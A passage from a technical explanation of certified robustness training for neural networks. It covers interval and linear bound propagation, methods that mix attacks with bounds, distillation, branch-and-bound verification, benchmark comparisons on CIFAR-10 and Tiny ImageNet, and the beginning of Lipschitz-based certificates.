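The training loss is the cross-entropy of the worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Cross-entropy rises when the correct class's score falls or another class's score rises, so this loss is at least as high as the loss on any input in the ball.

Suppose a two-class network has the margin f(x) + 0.5. The true margin never falls below 0.5, so the network is robust and its worst loss is log(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.474. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.974 and no certificate. Training on this bound then changes the weights to prevent an error that no input can cause, which usually lowers natural accuracy.

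Gowal and colleagues remove some of the slack by bounding the margins directly. If the correct score is h + 1 and the other score is h, with h between 0 and 2, separate limits allow a margin of 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting the two rows of weights in the last layer before computing any limits cancels h, and the margin comes out as exactly 1. Their full loss is

κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst-case scores)

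where κ sets how much weight ordinary accuracy receives.

### Bounds that remember the input

CROWN, a verification method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. A ReLU whose input z is never negative leaves it unchanged, and one whose input is never positive returns zero, so neither needs approximating. An unstable neuron, whose interval [l, u] contains zero in its interior, satisfies

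αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve.

In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so its ReLU is exactly x + 1. The other neuron is unstable with l = −1 and u = 1, so αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Because f subtracts this neuron, its upper line gives the lower bound on f, and its lower line gives the upper bound:

f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

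f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α

With α = 1, the bounds are [0, 1], the true range. The improvement comes from keeping x as a symbol until the end, so that x and −x can cancel. CROWN's standard rule sets α to 1 if u is greater than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small. Here u and |l| are equal, so α is 0 and the upper bound goes back to 2, giving [0, 2].

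In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient, then substitutes the preceding linear layer. It repeats this until the expression depends only on the input.

Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but not always. If an unstable neuron's input z ranges from −1 to 1.5, the standard rule uses z as the lower bound on the neuron's output. This bound goes down to −1, although ReLU never goes below 0. The weakness can be severe in networks trained with IBP. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that, for one such network, IBP certified 83.24% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 0.4, while CROWN certified 0.43%.

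Networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) adapt to interval bounds during training. When Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a nearly exact solver on their MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, IBP certified 91.79% of the images and the solver 91.95%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

### Two early methods

The first widely used certified training method relied on linear bounds. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter relaxed every unstable ReLU to a convex region, which turned the search for the worst score into a linear program. They used the program's dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound, so they didn't have to solve the program to optimality for every image.

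Their bounds are equivalent to giving the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). In the running example that slope is 1/2, and the bounds are [0, 1.5]. But the method was slow, even with random projections to speed it up. It took two minutes per epoch on a small MNIST network, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP.

Mirman and colleagues based their system, DiffAI, on abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on whole sets of inputs at once. They trained with several kinds of set, including boxes and zonotopes. A zonotope describes its coordinates with shared error terms, so it preserves some of the dependence between coordinates that a box loses. The box version, which is IBP, scaled to much larger networks than other certified methods did at the time.

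Gowal and colleagues kept the boxes but changed the loss, merged the last layer into the margins, and introduced the bounds gradually. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was 32.04%, compared with 21.78% for Wong and colleagues. Gowal's group told Zhang and colleagues that this result needed an additional PGD loss, without which it was 27.09%. At 2/255, Wong and colleagues' tighter bounds gave higher certified accuracy, 53.89% compared with 50.02%.

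### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

Full CROWN takes a lot of computation because choosing the lines for a ReLU requires limits on its input, and CROWN computes these limits with a separate backward calculation for every neuron in every layer. CROWN-IBP, by Zhang and colleagues, gets the limits for the inner layers from one IBP pass and runs the backward calculation only for the final margins. The amount of computation then grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically.

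The training loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) · IBP margin + β · CROWN-IBP margin

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also valid. Zhang and colleagues usually lowered β, the weight on the linear bounds, from 1 to 0 during training, so that the linear bounds helped at the start, when intervals are loosest, and training ended with IBP alone. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 they kept β at 1 throughout. With the best settings for each method on the same large network, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 53.97%, against 44.81% for IBP. At 8/255 the figures were 33.06% and 29.19%.

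The backward calculation still has to produce one margin per wrong class, which is slow when there are hundreds of classes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced loss fusion, which avoids this by treating the loss as the last operation of the network and bounding it directly, so the backward calculation starts from one number. This reduces the computation by a factor of about the number of classes, and it made such training possible on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The paper's software also derives linear bounds automatically for any network design, much as ordinary deep-learning software derives gradients.

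Loss fusion can make the trained network worse. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so training without loss fusion is practical, and Kaulen and colleagues generally got better networks that way.

### Getting IBP to train

IBP often fails to train if the full radius applies from the start, because the rule |W|r makes the radius grow rapidly through the layers. Standard initialisation draws weights with a variance of 2/n for a layer with n inputs. This keeps the size of ordinary activations steady because positive and negative terms partly cancel, but the absolute values in |W|r cannot cancel. With 1,000 inputs, a linear layer multiplies the radius by about 36, and ReLU then cuts it roughly in half. After five such layers the radius is nearly two million times its original size, and the loss contains almost no information about the image.

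Gowal and colleagues' solution was to begin at a radius of zero, where the two parts of the loss are identical, and to increase it slowly. Their experiments showed this schedule to be necessary. It was also slow, needing hundreds of epochs in some cases. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened it with three changes:

- They make the initial weights smaller, so that a linear layer roughly doubles the radius and ReLU halves it again.
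- They add a regularisation term while the radius is growing, which discourages the bounds from expanding and keeps a balance between active and inactive neurons.
- They put batch normalisation before every ReLU. This operation shifts and rescales each neuron's values by their mean and spread over the current batch.

Once the mean and spread are fixed, batch normalisation is a linear layer, and the centre-and-radius rule applies to it. Researchers usually measure both statistics on the unperturbed images. Mao and colleagues found that published implementations often handled them incorrectly. Some updated the statistics between computing the ordinary loss and the robust loss, so the two losses in a single update were computed on slightly different networks.

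A current training run has three phases:

1. Warm-up: the network trains on the ordinary loss for a few epochs at most.
2. Ramp-up: the radius grows from zero to its target, while κ falls from its starting value. Mao and colleagues hold the learning rate constant here.
3. Fine-tuning: training continues at the full radius, with two cuts in the learning rate.

Many recipes also include a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights to limit overfitting, and use a slightly larger radius in training than in testing. Gowal and colleagues trained at 1.1 times the test radius on CIFAR-10.

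The settings matter a great deal. Researchers after Gowal had largely stopped changing κ during training because they considered the change unnecessary. When Kaulen and colleagues let an automatic search choose all the settings together, the best runs of IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the ordinary loss more weight for longer than published recipes did. The best final β also depended on the radius, with high values working best at 2/255 and values near zero essential at 8/255.

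### Why looser bounds usually train better

Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks in practice. This is surprising because if one method's bounds are never looser than another's, the best network it could certify is at least as good. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed the effect in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training the same MNIST network with five kinds of bounds at a radius of 0.3. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

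| Bounds | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, linear part only | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bounds | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and keeps exact expressions for everything else, so its bounds are never looser than IBP's. It still trained a worse network. Since a perfect optimiser could not have done worse with hBox, the fault must lie in how gradient descent copes with these bounds.

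Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make optimisation harder. The first is discontinuity: the computed bound can jump when a weight changes by a tiny amount. This happens in the running example if the second neuron has an adjustable bias w, so that f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + w). Near w = 0, the true maximum is 1 − w. When w is slightly positive, CROWN's rule uses slope 1 and the bound is exact. At w = 0 or just below, it uses slope 0 and the bound is 2. The bound is flat there, so its gradient does not reflect that a tiny increase in w would cut it in half. IBP's bound is 2 on both sides, which is less accurate but has no jump.

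The other property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. An interval bound is piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, and they multiply and add such fractions layer after layer. With three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. That is a worst case, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

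The comparison of five methods is only suggestive, because they differ in many ways at once, but a second experiment better isolates the effect of discontinuity. Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals by 2 on each side before every ReLU, and certified accuracy fell to 73.4%. They then widened them by amounts between 0 and 2 that jumped as the intervals' limits moved, which made the bounds tighter than under constant widening but also discontinuous. With few jumps, the tighter bounds raised accuracy to 78.3%. With a hundred times as many jumps, accuracy fell to 68.0%, and with a thousand times as many, it fell to 11.3%, about what a network scores by always giving the same answer.

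They also tried to repair the existing bounds, but no variant beat IBP. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the jump at u = |l| but creates another where a neuron becomes permanently inactive.

Other researchers have pointed to different features of the loss. In 2021, Sungyoon Lee and colleagues emphasised smoothness, meaning how much the loss varies along the path training takes. Their theory assumes a limit on how fast the loss can change, and discontinuous bounds such as CROWN's violate that assumption. Zhang and colleagues observed that as the radius increased under Wong and colleagues' method, the weights stopped growing and then shrank, while certified accuracy fell. They conjectured that the linear bounds restrict the network too strongly. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

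### Later attempts with tighter bounds

If the shape of the loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to the weights. Averaging turns a jump into a slope and flattens shallow local minima. Too little noise leaves the jumps in place, and too much can erase the minimum that training should find.

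They estimated the average in two ways. One method, PGPE, compares the loss at pairs of randomly changed weights and doesn't need the gradient of the bounds. On a small MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, it raised the certified accuracy of training with CROWN's bounds from 90.04% to 91.53%, just above the 91.23% of ordinary IBP training. At a radius of 0.3, it reached 74.28%, below IBP's 77.23%. PGPE requires too much computation for larger networks.

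The other method, RGS, averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights and takes only twice as much computation as training with CROWN's bounds alone. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, it certified 59.34% of the test images at 2/255. MTL-IBP, which mixes IBP with attacks, certified 56.36% on the same network. CROWN's bounds still take too much computation to train the usual benchmark network, which has seven layers and about 17 million parameters.

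The paradox did not hold throughout these experiments. On a smaller five-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's bounds with ordinary gradients reached 53.16% at 2/255, against 45.36% for IBP. Wong and colleagues' method and CROWN-IBP had also outperformed IBP at this radius. IBP's advantage is clearest at large radii. Tighter bounds may do better at small radii because fewer neurons are unstable, which leads to fewer jumps.

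*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that loose bounds are still standard in training and tight ones in verification. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the most successful recent methods combine IBP with attacks to offset its loose bounds.

### Recurrent networks and unlimited inputs

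An image classifier has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much IBP's slack can compound. A recurrent network reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and applies the same update to its internal state at every step, so the slack could grow without limit. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, worked out when this happens.

In one example, each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85% of its length, and then adds a small input of size at most ε. The true state never gets longer than about 4.7ε. The update matrix has entries of ±0.6, so the |W|r term multiplies the interval's radius by 1.2 at every step, and after 50 steps the radius is about 23,000ε. The interval grows because a rotated box does not fit inside an upright box of the same size, so IBP has to use a larger box at each step.

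Mamba and minGRU, two popular recurrent designs for language, avoid the problem by multiplying each component of the state by its own number between 0 and 1. This doesn't rotate the state or flip any signs, so repeating it adds no slack, although IBP can still lose precision within each step. Older designs such as LSTM and GRU mix the components. In trained versions, the largest perturbation of a single token that IBP could certify shrank as the token got farther away, falling within 16 steps to about a ten-thousandth of its value for an adjacent token. IBP certified nothing at distances of 128 tokens or more.

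Xie and Alanwar also found a weakness in training on texts of limited length. In Mamba and minGRU, a component that forgets slowly also takes in new information slowly. If it keeps 99.99% of its value at each step, a persistent perturbation reaches only 5% of its full effect after 512 tokens. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making components slower, which delays most of the perturbation's effect until after the training text ends without removing it.

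Their remedy is to add to the loss a bound that covers any number of repetitions of a surrounding passage. They tested it on film reviews in which an adversary may replace words with synonyms, and limited each component's memory to about 512 tokens. The minGRU models reached a natural accuracy of 83.7% and were certified for every number of repetitions on 72.2% of the reviews, 2.8 points below the figure for the reviews alone. The memory limit makes this easier than it sounds, because distant repetitions have little influence on the answer. Mamba was less reliable, with natural accuracy below 78% in two of three runs.

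All of these models had two small layers. The certificates apply to the network evaluated in real arithmetic. Xie and Alanwar computed them in 64-bit floating point and rechecked most of them with the bounds widened to cover every rounding error, but they make no claim about a deployed float32 network.

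## Combining attacks with bounds, and choosing a method

Attacks underestimate the worst loss in the ball and interval bounds overestimate it, so a training loss that combines them could be closer to the true value than either.

The first combinations helped only at small radii. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, compared two of them, COLT and IBP-R, with IBP on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, COLT had a certified accuracy of 60.5% and IBP-R 62.0%, compared with 52.9% for IBP. At 8/255, they had 27.5% and 27.9%, compared with 35.0% for IBP. Later combinations roughly match or beat IBP at both radii.

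### A small box around an attack point

SABR, the method that Müller and colleagues proposed, applies IBP to a small part of the ball. For each training image, the software takes four steps:

1. It runs PGD in the full ball and keeps the point with the highest loss.
2. It sets a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is a fixed ratio between 0 and 1.
3. It moves the point inwards if necessary, so that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball.
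4. It runs IBP on this box and computes the usual loss from the resulting limits.

With λ = 1 this is IBP, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

The example network from the previous section has an input x between −1 and 1 and the margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5. The true worst margin is 0.5, at x = −1, but IBP on the whole range gives a lower bound of −0.5. With λ = 0.6, the centre moves from −1 to −0.4, so the box is [−1, 0.2] and IBP's lower bound is 0.3. With λ at 0.5 or less, the box never extends above zero, so the second neuron is always off and IBP gives exactly 0.5.

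Small boxes lose less precision in deep networks. A linear layer enlarges every box in proportion to its size. At a ReLU, an inactive neuron usually stays at zero if the box is small, but a large box extends part of the neuron's interval above zero, which widens the bounds in the next layer. Müller and colleagues proved that when inputs to the ReLUs are more often negative than positive, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width. Trained networks have more inactive than active neurons, so halving λ more than halves the width of the final bounds.

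SABR's gradients also conflict less with ordinary accuracy than IBP's do. At a radius of 2/255, Müller and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of each robust loss and that of the ordinary loss, where 1 means identical directions. It was 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05 and 0.56 for IBP. SABR reached a natural accuracy of 79.24% and a certified accuracy of 62.84%, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. At this radius, even SABR's small boxes restricted the network too much, so SABR also shrinks the box after every ReLU.

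### Bounds for the first layers, an attack for the rest

TAPS, a method from 2023, splits the network by depth. IBP propagates the whole ball through the first layers, which gives a box of possible activations at the split. PGD then runs on the remaining layers, searching this box for the activations that most increase the loss. IBP always makes the box too large, which raises the estimate of the worst-case loss. PGD may miss the worst points in the box, which lowers the estimate, so the two errors partly cancel.

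Training becomes more like PGD as the split moves towards the input, and more like IBP as it moves towards the output. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from the small box instead of the full ball.

TAPS runs a separate attack for each class because a verifier checks each class separately. With ten classes and an eight-step attack, the layers after the split need 90 times as much computation as in ordinary training, according to a formula from Melis and colleagues.

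### Weighted sums of the two losses

MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, is simpler:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss at the attack's best point) + α · (IBP loss)

Here α is the weight on the bounds. In the example network, the attack loss at x = −1 is 0.474 and the IBP loss is 0.974. With α = 0.5 the combined loss is 0.724, and with α = 0.01 it is 0.479. CC-IBP, a similar method, averages the margins before computing the loss. With α = 0.5, the margins of 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

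De Palma and colleagues call such losses expressive, meaning that they increase continuously from the attack loss to the loss computed from the bounds as α goes from 0 to 1. SABR's loss is also expressive, with λ in place of α.

The best α depends strongly on the radius. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 0.05 at 2/255 and from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255. Even a weight of 1% can have a large effect, because interval bounds become very wide in a network that has not adapted to them. If IBP's lower bound on a margin is −100, the IBP loss is about 100, and 1% of it adds 1 to the total.

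Lowering α or λ from 1 raises natural and adversarial accuracy. The effect on certified accuracy depends on the verifier. When Müller and colleagues lowered λ, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly, even though IBP was part of the training. With a complete verifier, certified accuracy first rose, because the network made fewer mistakes, and fell only when λ became too small to keep the network verifiable. Certifying the best networks therefore requires a stronger verifier than the one in their training loss.

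### Learning from a robust teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained teacher and give the student the same design as the teacher.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP:

loss = (1 − α) · KL( teacher's probabilities at x ‖ student's probabilities at the attacked x ) + α · (IBP loss)

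The attack targets the student, which is trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Apart from a constant, the first term is the adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities as labels. An ordinary label puts all the probability on one class, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. If a two-class teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the student's margin is log 9, about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother.

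CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the activations just before the last layer. It adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

β · Σᵢ max( (lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)² )

Here tᵢ is the teacher's i-th activation on the original image. The value lᵢ is a weighted average of the student's activation under attack and its lower IBP limit, and uᵢ is the same average with the upper limit. Both use the same α as in CC-IBP. The default β is 5 divided by the number of activations. At 2/255, raising β steadily increased natural and adversarial accuracy, while certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate β.

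The teacher does not have to be verifiable. At a radius of 2/255, a verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the CC-Dist teacher and 64.4% for its student. Across six training runs at that radius, CC-Dist raised average natural accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and certified accuracy did not change significantly.

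AD-CERT reached 79.21% natural and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and software, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist. Much of this gap probably comes from the setup, because CC-Dist's original result was more than four points higher than its result in this comparison. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

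The teacher's robustness accounts for only part of AD-CERT's gain. At 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%, still above the 34.80% that CC-IBP reached without a teacher.

### Why the training loss need not be a true bound

None of these mixed losses is guaranteed to be at least as high as the worst loss in the ball. In the example network, PGD might start at x = 0.5, where the margin is 1.5, and stay there because the gradient is zero. With λ = 0.2, SABR then propagates the box [0.3, 0.7] and computes a loss of 0.287, although the true worst loss is 0.474.

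Underestimating the loss only makes this update improve the network less than it could. The proof comes after training, from a sound verifier that checks the finished network over the full ball. The verifier doesn't use the training loss, so its certificate is valid however the weights were chosen. If an underestimated loss has left a weakness in the network, the verifier won't certify the affected images.

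MTL-IBP is less convenient for developers than IBP. A low enough IBP loss immediately certifies a training image, so developers can easily follow certified accuracy during training and keep the best weights, but a low MTL-IBP loss does not. For methods without a reliable measure of progress, Mao and colleagues average the weights from different points in training instead of trying to pick the best ones.

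As with any certificate, a later conversion to 8-bit integers makes a new check necessary.

### Branch and bound, and what it costs

The complete verifiers used with these methods split the problem at unstable neurons, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the ball. IBP could not certify the example network because the second neuron, ReLU(x), is unstable. The verifier therefore considers two cases:

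- If x is at most 0, the neuron outputs 0. The first neuron lies between 0 and 1, and the margin is at least 0.5.
- If x is at least 0, the first neuron lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the margin is again at least 0.5.

Together the cases cover the whole ball, so the network is robust. If one of the bounds had still been negative, the verifier would have split that case again at another neuron. When no unstable neurons remain, the network is linear within each case, and the verifier can find the exact minimum. Practical verifiers use linear bounds like CROWN's, which usually decide a case after fewer splits than interval bounds would.

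A network with n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and the training method greatly affects n. Müller and colleagues used IBP to count the neurons that might be unstable at 2/255. The average was 1.2% for a network trained with IBP, 3.7% for SABR and 65.5% for PGD. CNN7, the seven-layer network in most of these experiments, has about 230,000 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10, so even 1% is about 2,300, and verification is possible only because the bounds settle most cases early.

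To save time, Melis and colleagues try the fastest checks first:

1. They discard images that the network already gets wrong.
2. They run AutoAttack and discard images for which it succeeds.
3. They try IBP, then CROWN, then a version of CROWN that optimises its slopes for the image.
4. They run branch and bound on the remaining images for up to 400 seconds each.

Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 took about 72 hours on part of an A100 graphics processor, compared with about 7 hours to train the network. At 8/255, certification took about 10 hours.

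The last step matters most for the mixed methods at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN alone. At 2/255, CROWN certified 46.29% of the images for SABR, compared with 62.84% in the original publication, which used branch and bound. For MTL-IBP, the corresponding figures were 50.09% and 63.24%. For IBP, CROWN certified 53.21%, about the same as the published 52.85%. At 8/255, the gap for SABR was less than one percentage point.

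### CTBench: the same conditions for every method

Researchers used to compare a new method with figures copied from older papers, which had used other training schedules, verifiers and time limits. Authors also had more reason to tune their own method than its competitors. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues implemented all the methods in one library, trained them all on CNN7, tuned each one, and checked the results with the same verifier, MN-BaB. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image, and an image it could not decide in that time counted as uncertified.

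| Training | Radius | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
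| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

At 2/255, combining attacks with bounds improves both natural and certified accuracy. MTL-IBP beats IBP by 11 points in natural accuracy and by more than 8 in certified accuracy. STAPS comes close to MTL-IBP, with 77.05% natural and 64.21% certified accuracy, while TAPS, which doesn't use the small box, reaches 74.44% and 61.27%.

At 8/255, the three certified methods are within 0.13 points of one another in certified accuracy. That difference is too small to rank them, since MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 35.05% with a spread of 0.90 points when Melis and colleagues trained it three times at this radius. MTL-IBP's advantage of almost six points in natural accuracy is more substantial.

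The radius also determines how loose a network's interval bounds can be without hurting certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues measured how closely the interval bounds matched the best possible bounds in each network. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, so forcing a network to have tight ones wasted capacity. At large radii the pattern was much less clear, and certified accuracy fell when the pressure towards tight bounds was reduced carelessly.

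Some images are hard for every method. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of six networks, each trained with a different certified method. If the networks' failures had been independent, there would have been almost no such images.

### Fronts instead of single scores

Each row of such a table shows one compromise between natural and certified accuracy, and a different α would have given another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's whole Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. An automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark, and ranked them by natural accuracy and by the certified accuracy that fast, incomplete verifiers could establish. A complete verifier then checked a selection of the best networks, again with 1,000 seconds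 per image.

The table shows the two ends of each front on CIFAR-10, with natural accuracy before certified accuracy.

| Method | 2/255, highest natural | 2/255, highest certified | 8/255, highest natural | 8/255, highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
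| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |

At 2/255, SABR is the better choice for natural accuracy, and one of its networks combines 81.96% natural with 64.11% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, by a very small margin. The trade-off is clearer on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, where SABR reached 42.10% natural and 27.42% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 39.75% and 30.67%.

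At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when natural accuracy has priority, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy does. The highest certified accuracies of IBP and MTL-IBP differ by only 0.39 points, less than the half point that Kaulen and colleagues require to call a difference significant. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. This type of network may be the obstacle, because SortNet, whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at this radius.

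Tuning alone produced gains as large as those from some new methods. At 2/255, it improved on SABR's original result by 2.7 points in natural accuracy and 1.3 in certified accuracy, about as much as CC-Dist gained from its teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network had higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT's 28.19%. These comparisons are approximate because the studies used different verifiers and time limits. It remains unclear whether distillation would still help a thoroughly tuned baseline.

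All of these scores are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. At 2/255, every front chosen this way was worse than the one chosen on the test set, and at 8/255 nearly all were. Some of the loss may come from having fewer images to train on. The search also trained each combination only once, so some networks reached the fronts by luck.

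At 2/255, verifying the selected networks took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR, each on one H100 graphics processor. Verification averaged about 50 seconds per image, compared with 7 for networks trained with IBP. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the fronts almost unchanged.

### Choosing and tuning a method

The first decision is whether the application needs a proof. If resistance to known attacks is enough, adversarial training is the better choice, because certified training loses a lot of accuracy. In CTBench, MTL-IBP's natural accuracy at 8/255 was about 24 points lower than that of PGD training. The loss is also large on larger problems. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with a radius of only 1/255, CC-Dist reached 28.62% natural and 14.12% certified accuracy.

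For a certificate at a small radius, SABR and MTL-IBP are good starting points, and the choice between them depends on which accuracy matters more. If a robust network of the same design already exists, AD-CERT needs only one extra forward pass per batch. At a large radius, well-tuned IBP is a sensible starting point, because SABR and MTL-IBP with an eight-step attack take about five times as much computation per batch. A single attack step reduces this to about one and a half times as much, and Melis and colleagues used one step at 8/255.

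The settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for networks on their fronts give reasonable starting values:

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR: λ | 0.012–0.029 | 0.31–0.50 | 0.001–0.002 |
| SABR: attack radius ÷ test radius | 2.6–2.9 | 1.3–2.7 | 1.8–2.7 |
| MTL-IBP: α | 0.001–0.002 | 0.22–0.50 | 0.001 |
| MTL-IBP: attack radius ÷ test radius | 1.9–2.3 | 1.0 | 2.2–2.3 |

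The search capped λ and α at 0.5, and some of the best networks at 8/255 used that value, so higher values are worth trying at that radius. At small radii, the attack works better in a ball two or three times as large as the one used in the test, which gives the attack more influence on the loss.

These settings interact, so it is better to search them together than one at a time. While tuning α, Melis and colleagues tracked the share of unstable neurons and the share of images that IBP could certify. α is probably too high if natural accuracy is low and nearly all neurons are stable, and probably too low if many neurons are unstable and the verifier often times out.

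During the search, fast verifiers are a good guide at 8/255 but a less reliable one at 2/255. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the front, the rank correlation between the certified accuracies from CROWN and from the complete verifier was 0.98 at 8/255 and only 0.33 at 2/255. At small radii, it is therefore safer to run branch and bound on several candidates before choosing one. A limit of 100 seconds per image was enough on CIFAR-10, and 250 seconds on Tiny ImageNet. When computation is limited, Kaulen and colleagues recommend reducing the time limit before reducing the number of settings tried.

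Researchers should choose a configuration using images held out from training and keep the test set for a single final measurement. Training the chosen configuration several times shows how much its score depends on chance. The final certified accuracy is meaningful only with the radius, the verifier and the time limit, since a longer limit can raise the accuracy without any change to the network.

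## Guarantees from Lipschitz constants and from random noise

Two other kinds of certificate avoid bounding every neuron. A Lipschitz network is designed to limit how fast its scores can change, so one forward pass is enough for a proof. Randomised smoothing runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how clearly one class wins the vote. Both mostly certify l2 balls, whereas the methods above certify l∞ balls.

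### How fast the scores can change

A function F has the Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

and no smaller number will do. All lengths here are l2 norms. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper limit for the whole network. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. The sigmoid's is 1/4, according to Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, who correct an earlier published value of 1.

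A perturbation of length ε moves the vector of scores by at most Lε. The margin changes most when the highest score falls and another rises by the same amount, which gives an extra factor of √2. The network is therefore robust at x if

margin > √2 · L · ε

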